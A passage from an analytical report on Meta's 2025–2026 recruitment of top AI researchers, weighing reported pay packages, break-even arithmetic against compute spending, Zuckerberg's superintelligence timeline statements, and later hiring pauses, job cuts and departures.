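| Matt Deitke, second offer | $250 million | 4 | $62.5 million | New York Times, in Axios | Declined to comment on recruits' pay | Joined, summer 2025 |
| Andrew Tulloch (Thinking Machines Lab) | Up to $1.5 billion | At least 6 | Up to $250 million | Jin and Hagey | Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused; joined in October 2025 on undisclosed terms |
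| Unnamed leaders (OpenAI) | $1 billion or more | Not given | – | Patel and colleagues | None reported | Refused |

Deitke could reportedly receive up to $100 million of his $250 million in the first year, more than his annual average. That would leave $50 million for each of the other three years. Tulloch's $250 million a year is a maximum that assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price.

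### How far to trust the figures

No published contract or offer letter supports any of these figures. The 30 June memo confirms who joined but contains nothing about pay. The only document that gives a salary for anyone in the table is a 2016 email, quoted by Jin and Hagey, in which Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Elon Musk that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook and worried about taking a large pay cut.

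The best evidence that Meta paid unusual sums comes from its own executives. Bosworth told employees that Meta was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that those people "do command a premium". WIRED reported that he also confirmed $100 million packages for some new hires, as total pay rather than a signing bonus. He was speaking to thousands of people who earned far less, so he had good reason to play the figures down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* quotes a July interview with The Information in which Zuckerberg said that many of the specific numbers were wrong, but that there was "an absolute premium" for the most talented people. Neither man gave correct figures to replace the ones he disputed.

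The amounts for Pang, Deitke and Tulloch come from unnamed sources. The reporters may know that these sources saw the offers, but readers can't check. Candidates and their friends may also exaggerate, since a high figure helps in the next negotiation. Bloomberg, the New York Times and WIRED reported on different people and all arrived at totals between $200 million and $300 million, which is somewhat reassuring.

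The Tulloch figure is less certain. Stone disputed the description of Meta's offer but did not deny that there was one, and he said that any package depends on the share price rising. The Journal had also reported that the $1.5 billion depended on the share price, so the two accounts may be closer than they sound. For example, an offer of $500 million entirely in shares would be worth $1.5 billion if Meta's share price tripled. Both sides could then honestly describe the same offer, one using its value on the day and the other its best-case value.

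Altman's claim deserves the least weight. He was trying to keep his staff, and a reputation for paying $100 million bonuses would make Meta's actual offers look disappointing. The Decoder wondered whether he had heard the numbers inside OpenAI or was trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler thought it more likely that Altman had confused the signing bonus with the whole package. That would fit both Bosworth's account and WIRED's report of more than $100 million in the first year. If the shares vest immediately, a first year's pay and a signing bonus may be nearly the same to a recruit.

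Beyer's denial is stronger evidence than Altman's claim because Beyer knew his own contract. But he denied only the signing bonus and did not disclose his total pay.

### How common such pay was

Patel and colleagues wrote on 11 July that the typical offer for the new team was $200 million over four years, and that offers generally ran from $200 million to $300 million. They did not explain how they knew. Bosworth's reference to a small number of leadership roles suggests that such pay was exceptional. The two accounts differ on how many of the team's 50 members received such offers, though even all 50 would be a small number in a company of Meta's size.

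Other reports from June give much lower figures. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who had spoken to several candidates, told Goldman that Zuckerberg was offering at least $2 million a year, and later claimed on LinkedIn that he was negotiating over $10 million a year in cash for people at large AI laboratories. Two sources told the newsletter Newcomer of offers ranging from $2 million a year ($8 million over four years) to $20 million a year. The highest of these is 40% of the $50 million a year that Patel and colleagues called typical.

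Meta may have raised its offers as the summer went on, as it did for Deitke. It may also have paid a few people much more than the rest. WIRED's sources said at least ten of the largest offers went to OpenAI staff, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* states that none of the ten people who left OpenAI for Meta had been offered $300 million. If both reports are right, OpenAI staff refused some of the largest offers.

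"Leadership" also seems to have been a loose term. Axios describes Deitke as a researcher, not an executive, and at 24 he had little experience running a large team. So probably more people received the high pay than Bosworth implied, but fewer than Patel and colleagues suggested. Perhaps 10 to 20 recruits had packages of $100 million or more, but the evidence is too thin to be confident in that estimate.

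Lutz puts median pay for research scientists at Meta at around $400,000 a year, so $50 million is about 125 times as much. But Meta was trying to hire top researchers, and Nolan reports that those at OpenAI were already rumoured to earn more than $10 million a year, so Meta was paying about five times as much. Nolan also reports that OpenAI had offered some of them retention bonuses of over $2 million and more than $20 million in equity to stop them leaving for Safe Superintelligence.

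Pay in AI had already been climbing for a decade. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later item from DeepLearning.AI, cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff costs were $345,000 per employee in 2014. It reports that top pay had reached about $500,000 by 2017 and that packages for the best-paid software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. The 2025 offers were a far larger jump than any of these increases.

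### What Meta's accounts show

American rules require a company to publish the pay of its most senior executives but not of its researchers, however much they earn. Readers therefore can't use Meta's accounts to confirm any individual offer, though a large change in total pay could in principle show up there.

On its July 2025 earnings call, Meta told investors that employee compensation would be the second-largest source of growth in its 2026 expenses, after infrastructure. It expected to keep hiring technical staff in priority areas and to pay a full year's compensation to those who had joined during 2025. The guidance did not separate the superintelligence team's pay from that of other technical staff, so it is little help in estimating the size of the packages.

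Even the highest estimates of the offers would barely show up in Meta's total costs, which were about $118 billion in 2025 (revenue minus operating income). If all 50 members of the planned team had received $200 million each over four years, they would have cost $2.5 billion a year, or roughly 2% of that total. A $35,000 raise for each of Meta's other employees would have cost about the same. If only 15 people had such packages, the yearly cost would have been $750 million, or 0.6%. Meta's accounts are therefore compatible with both Bosworth's version and that of Patel and colleagues.

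The $750 million would also have been less than 1% of Meta's operating income, so Zuckerberg could have approved it without being at all sure that superintelligence was near.

### Who refused

Many of the people Zuckerberg most wanted did not join Meta. According to Nolan, he reportedly failed to recruit Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect. After Mira Murati refused to sell Thinking Machines Lab, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, but none had left by August. By then he had hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, both of whom had previously spent years at Meta. Meta hired perhaps a tenth of the people it contacted at OpenAI, though some of them may not have received job offers.

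According to Jin and Hagey's sources, the researchers who stayed at OpenAI said they did so because they thought it was closest to AGI, preferred a smaller company, and did not want their work to go into a product funded mainly by advertising. Some of WIRED's sources at OpenAI also doubted they would have as much influence at Meta. Loyalty to particular leaders mattered too, especially at Thinking Machines, where more than 20 people had followed Murati from OpenAI.

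Meta's reputation was another obstacle. Early in 2025 the company had dismissed about 3,600 employees, around 5% of its workforce, whom Zuckerberg described as low performers. One researcher told Goldman that people did not trust the company after that. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, thought high pay would not keep people if other researchers saw a job at Meta as a black mark on a CV. The investment firm SignalFire, cited by Nolan, put Meta's employee retention at 64%, compared with 80% at Anthropic.

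Candidates who refused $50 million a year from Meta were not necessarily choosing idealism over wealth, because some did not need the money. Das told Goldman that many researchers could be persuaded at the right price, but that others were already too rich. OpenAI's staff also held equity in a company whose value was rising quickly, and Altman reminded them that they would all do well financially if it succeeded.

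Because OpenAI was believed to be nearest to AGI, its researchers who expected AGI soon had the strongest reason to stay, since leaving might mean missing it. The sooner they expected it, the more Meta had to pay to hire them. Part of what Meta offered therefore reflects the researchers' expectations, and would have been just as high if Zuckerberg had thought AGI was decades away.

Tulloch joined Meta in October despite his earlier refusal. A Thinking Machines spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons". Reuters received no comment from Meta. Without knowing the terms, it is impossible to tell whether Meta had improved its offer or Tulloch had changed his mind about his own company.

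### OpenAI's response

Within two weeks of Altman's boast, eight researchers had left OpenAI for Meta. Four of them, Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren, signed on 27 June, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. An OpenAI engineer called their departure a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted. The next day Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Chen also promised that the company was "recalibrating comp" and looking for creative ways to reward its best people (Kopytoff 2025, *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*). Altman told researchers that Meta had missed its first choices and gone "quite far down their list", and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". But according to Bosworth, Altman had been making counteroffers since June, and The Verge reported that some employees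 received bonuses worth millions of dollars in August, shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI could not easily keep funding such pay from its income, because its share-based pay for 2024 had already reached $4.4 billion, more than its revenue that year.

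## July to September 2025: Zuckerberg's reasons and the arithmetic of compute per researcher

Meta could fund such pay from its income, and Zuckerberg argued that the sums were modest compared with its spending on data centres. He said this on 14 July 2025 in an interview with Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information, who published the transcript as *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook* (Lessin, 2025).

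### A small team with many chips

Zuckerberg told Lessin that recruits for other parts of Meta asked what their scope would be, while AI researchers asked for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips that train AI models. He therefore saw compute per researcher (a laboratory's research compute divided by the number of researchers sharing it) as an advantage in recruiting as well as in research. He thought the press had paid too little attention to it as a reason people joined.

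His claim about what researchers want is plausible. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train models with and without it. If chips are scarce, the researcher has to wait for other people's runs to finish or use models so small that the result may not hold for a large one. With more chips per person, researchers can test more ideas each year, and on larger models.

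He also wanted the team to be small, ideally "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head". On Meta's earnings call of 30 July he contrasted this with Instagram and the advertising system, where hundreds or thousands of people can work productively because each can run tests without understanding the rest. A frontier model depends on one very large training run, in which one person's choice can spoil another's work. In Behemoth, for example, the attention design that Patel and colleagues criticised damaged the whole model's ability to reason.

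A small team also raises compute per researcher, since halving the number of researchers doubles it without any new chips. In July Zuckerberg said that Meta was going to have by far the most compute per researcher. In September he told the journalist Alex Heath that Meta was already "way higher" than any other laboratory. Prometheus, the first of Meta's new giant data centres, was not due to start running until 2026, so the small size of the team probably explains much of the September claim. Heath saw only a couple of dozen researchers when he visited the team's office, as he describes in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*.

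Outsiders can't check the claim because laboratories don't publish their research compute and may define "researcher" differently. A competitor that counted only the people designing its largest training runs would also report a very high figure.

Finally, Zuckerberg told Lessin that if Meta was going to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, it made sense to do "whatever it takes" to hire the "50 or 70" top researchers who would use it. The blogger Manton Reece quotes a Threads post in which Zuckerberg promised the same "hundreds of billions" and said Meta's business could supply the capital. Siegler agreed that a few hundred million dollars for people was small compared with those sums.

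### The break-even calculation

Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72.2 billion, 84% more than in 2024 (Meta, 2026). Matt Deitke's reported pay package averages $62.5 million a year, about 0.09% of the 2025 total.

Suppose that compute is worth at least what Meta pays for it, as Meta must believe if it keeps buying. Let *C* be a year's spending on compute, *w* a researcher's pay for the year, and *g* the proportion by which the researcher increases what the compute yields. The hire pays for itself if *g* × *C* is greater than *w*, or equivalently if *g* is greater than *w*/*C*. If *w* is Deitke's pay and *C* is all of Meta's capital expenditure, *g* only has to exceed 0.09%.

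That is a small improvement. A failed training run that wasted 1% of a year's compute spending would cost $722 million. A researcher with a 9% chance each year of preventing one such failure would save enough, on average, to cover a salary of $62.5 million, even if they contributed nothing else.

By the same arithmetic, a team of one hundred hires at $50 million a year each, the rate Patel and colleagues called typical, would cost $5 billion a year. That is about 7% of capital expenditure for 2025, and 3.4% of $145 billion, the top of the range Meta (2026) forecast in October for 2026. One hundred is almost certainly too many, since Zuckerberg spoke of 50 or 70 researchers and probably far fewer received such packages.

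### How well the argument holds up

The 0.09% figure makes the argument look stronger than it is because it counts all of Meta's capital expenditure, and Meta said most of that supported the core business. An expert on reasoning models does little, at least directly, for the system that chooses which advertisement to show. Meta did not publish the share it spent on frontier models. If it was a quarter, the relevant compute cost $18 billion and the break-even improvement rises to 0.35%.

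Capital expenditure also buys equipment that lasts for years. A server bought in 2025 should still be working in 2028, whereas a researcher's pay for 2025 buys one year's work. Depreciation, which spreads an asset's price over its useful life, is closer to the yearly cost of the machines. Meta's charge for 2025, which includes some amortisation, was $18.6 billion. This is probably too low, because it leaves out electricity and because much of what Meta bought in 2025 had barely begun to depreciate. The true yearly cost lies between depreciation and capital expenditure.

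| What the pay is compared with | Amount | Improvement needed to cover one hire at $62.5 million | Cost of 100 hires at $50 million, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 0.09% | 7% |
| A quarter of it (assumed frontier share) | $18.1 billion | 0.35% | 28% |
| All depreciation, 2025 | $18.6 billion | 0.34% | 27% |
| A quarter of it (assumed frontier share) | $4.7 billion | 1.3% | 107% |
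| Top of forecast capital expenditure, 2026 | $145 billion | 0.04% | 3.4% |

On the least favourable of these assumptions, 100 researchers would cost slightly more than the machines they used, and even 15 would cost 16% as much as the machines. Zuckerberg would then be wrong to call the pay "quite small" in 2025, though the description would become more accurate as Meta's spending grew. The case for any single hire is stronger, since a good researcher might well improve a laboratory's results by 1.3%.

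But nobody can measure whether a particular researcher does. A laboratory does few very large training runs and changes many things between them, so it can't isolate one person's contribution. The contribution could even be negative, if a famous recruit persuades colleagues to use months of compute on a bad idea. Meta also has to compare each recruit with the person it would otherwise have hired. If someone earning $10 million would have done almost as well, the extra $52.5 million buys only the difference between them.

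The calculation also assumes that the compute is worth its price. On the July call Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said she did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue in 2025 or 2026. If the frontier compute turns out to be worth half what it cost, each researcher has to add twice as much to break even, though the data centres would then be a much larger mistake than the pay.

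Even if all these assumptions hold, the break-even figure is only the most Meta should pay, and doesn't explain the price it offered. An engineer who could bring all of Meta's new compute into service one day earlier would add about 0.27% to a year's use of it, three times what Deitke needs to add. Meta doesn't pay data-centre engineers three times as much as Deitke, because it can hire them for less. Zuckerberg's argument explains why Meta could afford such large offers. Meta had to make them because many laboratories wanted the same people and it had become an unattractive employer after Llama 4.

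Teams may also matter more than individuals. Patel and colleagues list unresolved disagreements between research groups among several causes of Behemoth's failure. Fifty excellent researchers from competing laboratories, on very unequal pay, could easily have the same trouble. Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI* reports Altman's warning that Meta's approach would lead to deep cultural problems. The worry was reasonable, though Altman was losing staff to Meta and had a motive to say so.

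Thinking about the whole team does help Zuckerberg's case in one respect, though. Meta's last large training run had gone badly, so a team that could make the next one work would improve the yield of Meta's frontier compute by far more than 28%. OpenAI's models were already good, so it could not expect as large an improvement from the same people. Because Meta had wasted more of its compute, it may have valued these researchers more than their existing employers did.

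### What the pay shows once Meta has committed to the compute

The break-even calculation doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. An executive who expects it in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 should both be willing to pay $62.5 million for a researcher if both have decided to spend $18 billion a year on frontier models and think the researcher would improve the results by 0.35%. The second executive might want the models for chatbots, smart glasses and customer service. For an observer who already knows about the data centres, the pay offers are therefore about equally likely whether Zuckerberg expects superintelligence early or late, and they provide little further evidence about his timelines.

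The data centres themselves are better evidence, because they cost far more and Meta had to start on them years before it knew what its models could do. Meta also committed to them before the hiring. According to Patel and colleagues, it leased more data-centre capacity in advance in the second half of 2024 than any other hyperscaler (the largest data-centre operators). At the end of that year it broke ground on Hyperion, a site in Louisiana that should eventually draw five gigawatts of power. One gigawatt could supply hundreds of thousands of homes.

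The hiring spree barely changed the spending plan for 2025. In July Li raised the bottom of the forecast from $64 billion to $66 billion and left the top at $72 billion. The larger change was for 2026, when she expected capital expenditure to grow by roughly $30 billion, about as much as in 2025, mainly because of generative AI. The 2026 forecast is more informative than the 2025 total because Meta could no longer attribute most of the growth to advertising.

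Meta's construction methods also suggest hurry. Zuckerberg told Lessin that he did not want to wait four years for concrete buildings, so Meta was putting chips in weatherproof tents. Patel and colleagues found no diesel generators at these sites and thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. Meta was also having two 200-megawatt gas plants built in Ohio because the local grid could not supply enough power. If Meta had merely wanted plenty of compute eventually, it would have had less reason to give up reliability for an earlier start. But the hurry may have had more to do with competitors than with any date for superintelligence. Patel and colleagues say the tents were inspired by how quickly Elon Musk's company xAI had built its data centre in Memphis.

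Meta's commitment was also looser than "hundreds of billions" suggests. Li said on the call that Meta has to build the shells and networks of its data centres early, but that it orders the servers, which make up most of the cost, when it needs them. It can then decide whether to use them for frontier models or advertising. She was also looking for outside investors to share the cost of some sites, partly so that Meta could adjust if its needs changed. If superintelligence seemed further off, Meta could order fewer servers or use them to rank posts. The compute is therefore moderate evidence that Zuckerberg took seriously the possibility of superintelligence arriving soon, and stronger evidence than any researcher's pay.

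### What Zuckerberg said about timing

In the interview with Lessin, Zuckerberg said the industry was debating whether superintelligence would be possible in three, five or seven years, and he didn't think anyone knew. He said Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in the next two to three years, and he believed there was "a shot at that".

This is a policy rather than a forecast. A homeowner who buys fire insurance prepares for a fire but probably doesn't expect one. Zuckerberg gave no number, so "a shot" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance.

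On 30 July Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He expected the rest of the decade to be "the decisive period" for determining whether the technology would empower individuals or replace large parts of society. He could be right about this even if superintelligence arrives after 2030, because people could settle the technology's direction before then.

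On the earnings call the same day, he explained to investors why he was planning for superintelligence to arrive early. He said that at each step so far, the assumptions of fastest progress had been the most accurate, and that this had continued in 2025. He saw "a very high chance" that the world would look quite different in a few years. Meta told its employees to "take Superintelligence seriously", on the principle that it would shape all of the company's systems within a few years rather than a quarter or two. On the call, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", a demanding standard for a technology that Meta was to treat as two or three years away.

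The good record of the fastest forecasts gives some reason to trust them. But those forecasts concerned systems well short of superintelligence, and progress could slow down before reaching it. They had also been right about the industry as a whole, while Meta fell behind. When Lessin asked Zuckerberg whether he had felt behind after Llama 4, he replied that the field kept moving faster than Meta expected. In September he told Heath more directly that Meta had not been on track to reach the frontier, so he had decided to step back and build a new lab.

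Zuckerberg's other evidence in July was that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He explained to Heath that a team at Facebook had used Llama 4 to build an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and that the agent had made some improvements to the Facebook algorithm. He compared the improvements to work that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion, and said they were a low percentage of all the improvements to Facebook and Instagram.

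That is a useful result, but the agent improved Facebook's recommendations, not Llama 4. People who argue that self-improvement could lead quickly to superintelligence usually mean AI that builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. An agent that adjusts a news feed is far from that. Unless Meta had stronger results that it kept private, its evidence that superintelligence was "now in sight" was weak.

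Zuckerberg was speaking to people he needed to persuade: researchers deciding whether to join, and investors who wanted to know why expenses were rising. His statements do at least fit with the hurried construction. They also fit with his decision to give the researchers no deadlines, surprising as that may seem in someone who expects superintelligence within three years. He told Heath that the researchers would put enough pressure on themselves, and that a target of six or nine months would only tempt them to settle for less than "the full thing".

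### The $200 billion argument

Zuckerberg made his clearest statement about risk in September, on Heath's podcast Access. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he thought "the risk is higher on the other side". He said that if superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be poorly positioned for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

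This is a choice between two plans when nobody knows which future will occur. In the table, $200 billion stands for his "couple of hundred billion", and *L* is what Meta would lose by being late.

| | Superintelligence possible in three years | Possible in five years or later |
|---|---|---|
| Meta builds for three years | No loss | $200 billion misspent |
| Meta builds for five years | Loss of *L* | No loss |

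Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence is possible in three years, and *L* the loss from being late. Building fast has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $200 billion, and building slowly has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Building fast is better if *p* exceeds $200 billion divided by ($200 billion + *L*). If being late would also cost $200 billion, that threshold is 50%. It falls to about 17% if being late would cost $1 trillion, and to about 9% at $2 trillion.

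So Zuckerberg could think superintelligence was unlikely to arrive early and still choose to build for it. If he really thought *L* was several times larger than $200 billion, his remark is better evidence of the stakes he had in mind than of his timelines.

If Meta's 2025 operating income of $83.3 billion continued forever without growth, it would be worth $833 billion before tax at a discount rate of 10% a year. By that measure, a loss of $1 trillion is somewhat more than the value of Meta's whole existing business. Someone who thought that missing superintelligence would cost Meta half its present profits would put *L* at about $417 billion, and the argument would then hold only if the probability were at least 32%. It holds at low probabilities only for someone who thinks that superintelligence could destroy most of Meta's business or create a new one of similar size.

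The table is also based on the assumption that building fast protects Meta completely. But Meta had just produced a disappointing model, Llama 4, despite having a great deal of compute. If building fast gave Meta only a 50% chance of avoiding the loss, the threshold at $1 trillion would rise from 17% to 29%. But some of the misspent money would not be wasted, since Meta could use surplus chips for advertising or later models. If it recovered half of the $200 billion, the threshold would fall back to 17%.

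Hiring researchers was a way to improve that 50% chance. Suppose Zuckerberg put the probability of early superintelligence at 20% and the loss from missing it at $1 trillion. One hundred researchers at $50 million a year would cost $20 billion over four years. Hiring them would be worth it if they raised Meta's chance of success by ten percentage points, even if they achieved nothing when superintelligence came later.

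Meta could also survive being wrong, though losing $200 billion, about 2.4 years of its 2025 operating income, would be painful. Zuckerberg told Heath that an AI bubble was "quite possible". In past booms, such as those in railways and internet fibre, companies had taken on too much debt and failed when demand paused. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he acknowledged Meta's survival did not depend on AI's success, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. A $200 billion gamble by Meta therefore shows less confidence than the same gamble by either of them would.

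That cushion was getting thinner. In July Zuckerberg had told Lessin that Meta could pay for basically all of the construction from its cash flow, but its long-term debt doubled during 2025, from $28.8 billion to $58.7 billion. It still had $43.6 billion of free cash flow (cash left after capital expenditure). *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the investor Michael Burry's prediction that Meta's return on invested capital would "crash" because it was giving up its ability to earn enormous profits without enormous construction costs. If he was right, Meta stood to lose more than the wasted money, and the table's figure for misspending should be higher than $200 billion.

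At a White House dinner on 4 September, Zuckerberg gave President Trump a larger figure, saying Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then caught him apologising to Trump and saying he "wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with". Li later clarified that the $600 billion was the "total envelope" for Meta's American plans, including ordinary business operations. Meta would presumably have spent much of it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much Zuckerberg was willing to stake on superintelligence.

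His example compared timelines of three and five years. If he had compared three years with twenty, the case for building fast would have been much weaker, because Meta would have worn out several generations of chips before superintelligence arrived. The argument makes most sense for someone who thinks superintelligence will probably come within the working life of what Meta is building, or who expects the data centres to pay for themselves in the meantime. Li's remarks about moving servers between uses suggest that Meta was also counting on other ways to earn the money back.

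## August 2025 to November 2026: the hiring pause, the job cuts and who stayed

By the middle of August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, about as many as Bloomberg had reported Zuckerberg wanted. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had stopped hiring. It counted more than 20 hires from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic.

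### The pause

The freeze covered the whole AI division and also barred employees from moving between its teams. Managers could still fill business-critical roles if Wang agreed. Meta did not tell staff when the freeze would end. A spokesperson called it "basic organizational planning". *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) quotes the internal memo, which attributed the pause to budget planning for 2026 after a year of "significant change and growth". According to the memo, many other parts of Meta had made similar hiring pauses over the previous two years. Wang wrote on X that Meta was "only investing more and more" in the division.

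This explanation is plausible, since a company that has just hired 50 very expensive people has good reason to decide what they will do before it hires more. Investors' worries about cost may also have played a part. On 18 August analysts at Morgan Stanley warned that lavish pay in shares at Meta and Google might produce breakthroughs or dilute shareholders' value "without any clear innovation gains". But the freeze had begun the week before, so that warning can't have caused it.

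Meta was soon hiring again. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported on 22 October that the company had recently hired Andrew Tulloch and Ananya Kumar, a research scientist from OpenAI. Either the freeze had ended by then or Wang was making exceptions to it.

### Four groups

Wang also reorganised the division in August. Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* described a split into four groups. TBD Lab, led by Wang, would train the largest models. FAIR would continue longer-term research, Friedman's group would put AI into Meta's products, and a fourth group would run the infrastructure.

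Wang dissolved AGI Foundations, the team behind the latest Llama models, and moved its members into the new groups. At least three of them announced their departures around 15 August, a vesting date for Meta employees' shares. Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the Llama work, did not get a group to run, and that Meta was no longer working on a public release of Behemoth. This fits LeCun's account, in which Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone connected with Llama 4.

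One of Murphy and colleagues' sources said that Wang and Zuckerberg were struggling to agree on a timeline for reaching superintelligence, and that Zuckerberg was urging the team to move faster. Meta dismissed this as "manufactured tension without basis in fact". If the source was right, Zuckerberg was more impatient than Wang, whom he had hired to lead the work, and was putting more pressure on the researchers than he admitted to Heath a few weeks later. That would be more direct evidence about his timelines than any pay package. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and a chief executive whose last model had failed might demand faster progress whatever he believed about superintelligence.

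A former insider told the same reporters that some recruits were frustrated by Meta's bureaucracy and had to compete for computing power they had been promised. Meta replied that it believed TBD Lab had the most computing power per researcher in the industry. Both statements could be true, because a high average doesn't guarantee that each researcher gets computing power when they need it.

### The first departures

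Shengjia Zhao, the most senior scientist among the new hires, threatened to quit within days of joining and signed paperwork to return to OpenAI, according to Murphy and colleagues. Shortly afterwards, Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Meta says Zhao had led the scientific work from the start, and that it waited until the team was in place to make his title official. If he did sign the paperwork, his pay alone was not enough to keep him.

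Ethan Knight, a machine-learning researcher, did leave after less than a month. According to most reports, Avi Verma, formerly of OpenAI, did too. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) cites WIRED's report that both men went back to OpenAI. Meta told Field that Knight was the only active member of TBD Lab to have left, and that Verma had never started there. Murphy and colleagues' source likewise said that Verma had completed Meta's onboarding but never turned up for his first day.

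Press reports often put a third researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, in the same group. He had joined Meta in April, before the hiring spree, and according to Meta he never took up a role in TBD Lab either. So by the end of August, Meta had lost one or two of its 50-odd recruits, or at most 4%. Most of the others who left that month were long-serving employees, such as Chaya Nayak, who went to OpenAI after nine years at Meta.

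### The October job cuts

On 22 October Wang told staff that Meta was cutting about 600 of the several thousand jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, which was still recruiting. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) noted that TBD Lab included many of the highly paid recent hires.

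Wang's reason was that the division had become too slow. With fewer people, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". He encouraged the affected employees to apply for other jobs at Meta, and the company expected most of them to find one, according to Axios. So the cuts may have saved much less money than 600 departures would have. But they moved people away from AI research and products, which is a better guide to Zuckerberg's priorities.

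The cuts at FAIR are the most informative about timing, because its projects had the longest horizons. If Zuckerberg expected superintelligence in three years, most of FAIR's work would have come too late to matter, whereas a fifteen-year timeline would have given him good reason to protect a laboratory that looked for new methods. Wang's August memo also suggests a shift toward nearer-term work, since he wanted to build FAIR's ideas into TBD Lab's large training runs. But a company that only wanted to catch up with OpenAI's current models would also have taken people off long-term research. Meta also did not publish how many of the 600 jobs were at FAIR, so the cuts are only modest evidence that Zuckerberg expected superintelligence soon.

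### Yann LeCun's exit

The reorganisation also placed LeCun, still Meta's chief AI scientist, under Wang. In his Financial Times interview in January 2026, LeCun said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He wanted to build AI that learns how the physical world works, and he had argued for years that language models, like those TBD Lab was training, would not lead to human-level intelligence.

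Yann LeCun left over the direction of research and his freedom to choose it, so his exit is not evidence that Meta was losing interest in superintelligence. Zuckerberg was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on an approach that his own chief scientist considered a dead end. If Zuckerberg had strong faith in language models, he would not have tried very hard to keep LeCun, but the same would be true if he had merely tired of hearing his most famous scientist criticise the company's strategy in public.

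### Later departures

Tulloch left in September 2026, about eleven months after he joined. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new family of Muse models and an assistant of the same name. The Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* repeated that it was unclear why he left and whether he would continue AI research elsewhere. The delay suggests he didn't leave in anger, though his contract may have given him a reason to wait.

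Trapit Bansal, one of the first recruits from OpenAI, left in November 2026 after about sixteen months.

| Recruit | Joined | Left | Destination | Reported package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avi Verma | Summer 2025, but never started work | August 2025 | OpenAI | – |
| Ethan Knight | Summer 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI | – |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | September 2026 | Unknown when he left | Undisclosed, after he refused the disputed $1.5 billion offer |
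| Trapit Bansal | June 2025 | November 2026 | – | No figure reported |

The table lists only a few well-known departures. It leaves out Ruoming Pang, Matt Deitke, Zhao, Friedman and Gross, but that is not evidence that they were still at Meta in November 2026.

Early departures reduce what the reported packages cost Meta. If a recruit's $200 million in shares vests evenly over four years, the recruit keeps about $46 million after leaving at eleven months, or about $67 million at sixteen. Meta would have saved little on any grants that vested immediately.

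### Later hires

Meta kept recruiting throughout this period, often from the same companies as before, especially Thinking Machines Lab, which Zuckerberg had failed to buy. Joshua Gross (not the Daniel Gross who came from Safe Superintelligence) moved from there to Meta in the spring of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* then cited a Business Insider count of five Thinking Machines founding members whom Meta had hired, including Tulloch. Some people moved the other way, including Soumith Chintala, who had created the widely used AI programming framework PyTorch at Meta and became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines.

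Luke Metz joined Meta from OpenAI in August 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) said he would report to Wang. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* reported that Meta was his third frontier laboratory in eight months. His arrival shows that Meta could still attract leading researchers a year after the hiring spree, but his record gives the company little reason to expect him to stay.

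Meta also recruited people to build its data centres. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SemiAnalysis's report of the previous summer, reports that Meta hired three members of OpenAI's compute team in April. By July one had quit because of what Kan and colleagues call culture issues in Meta's infrastructure organisation.

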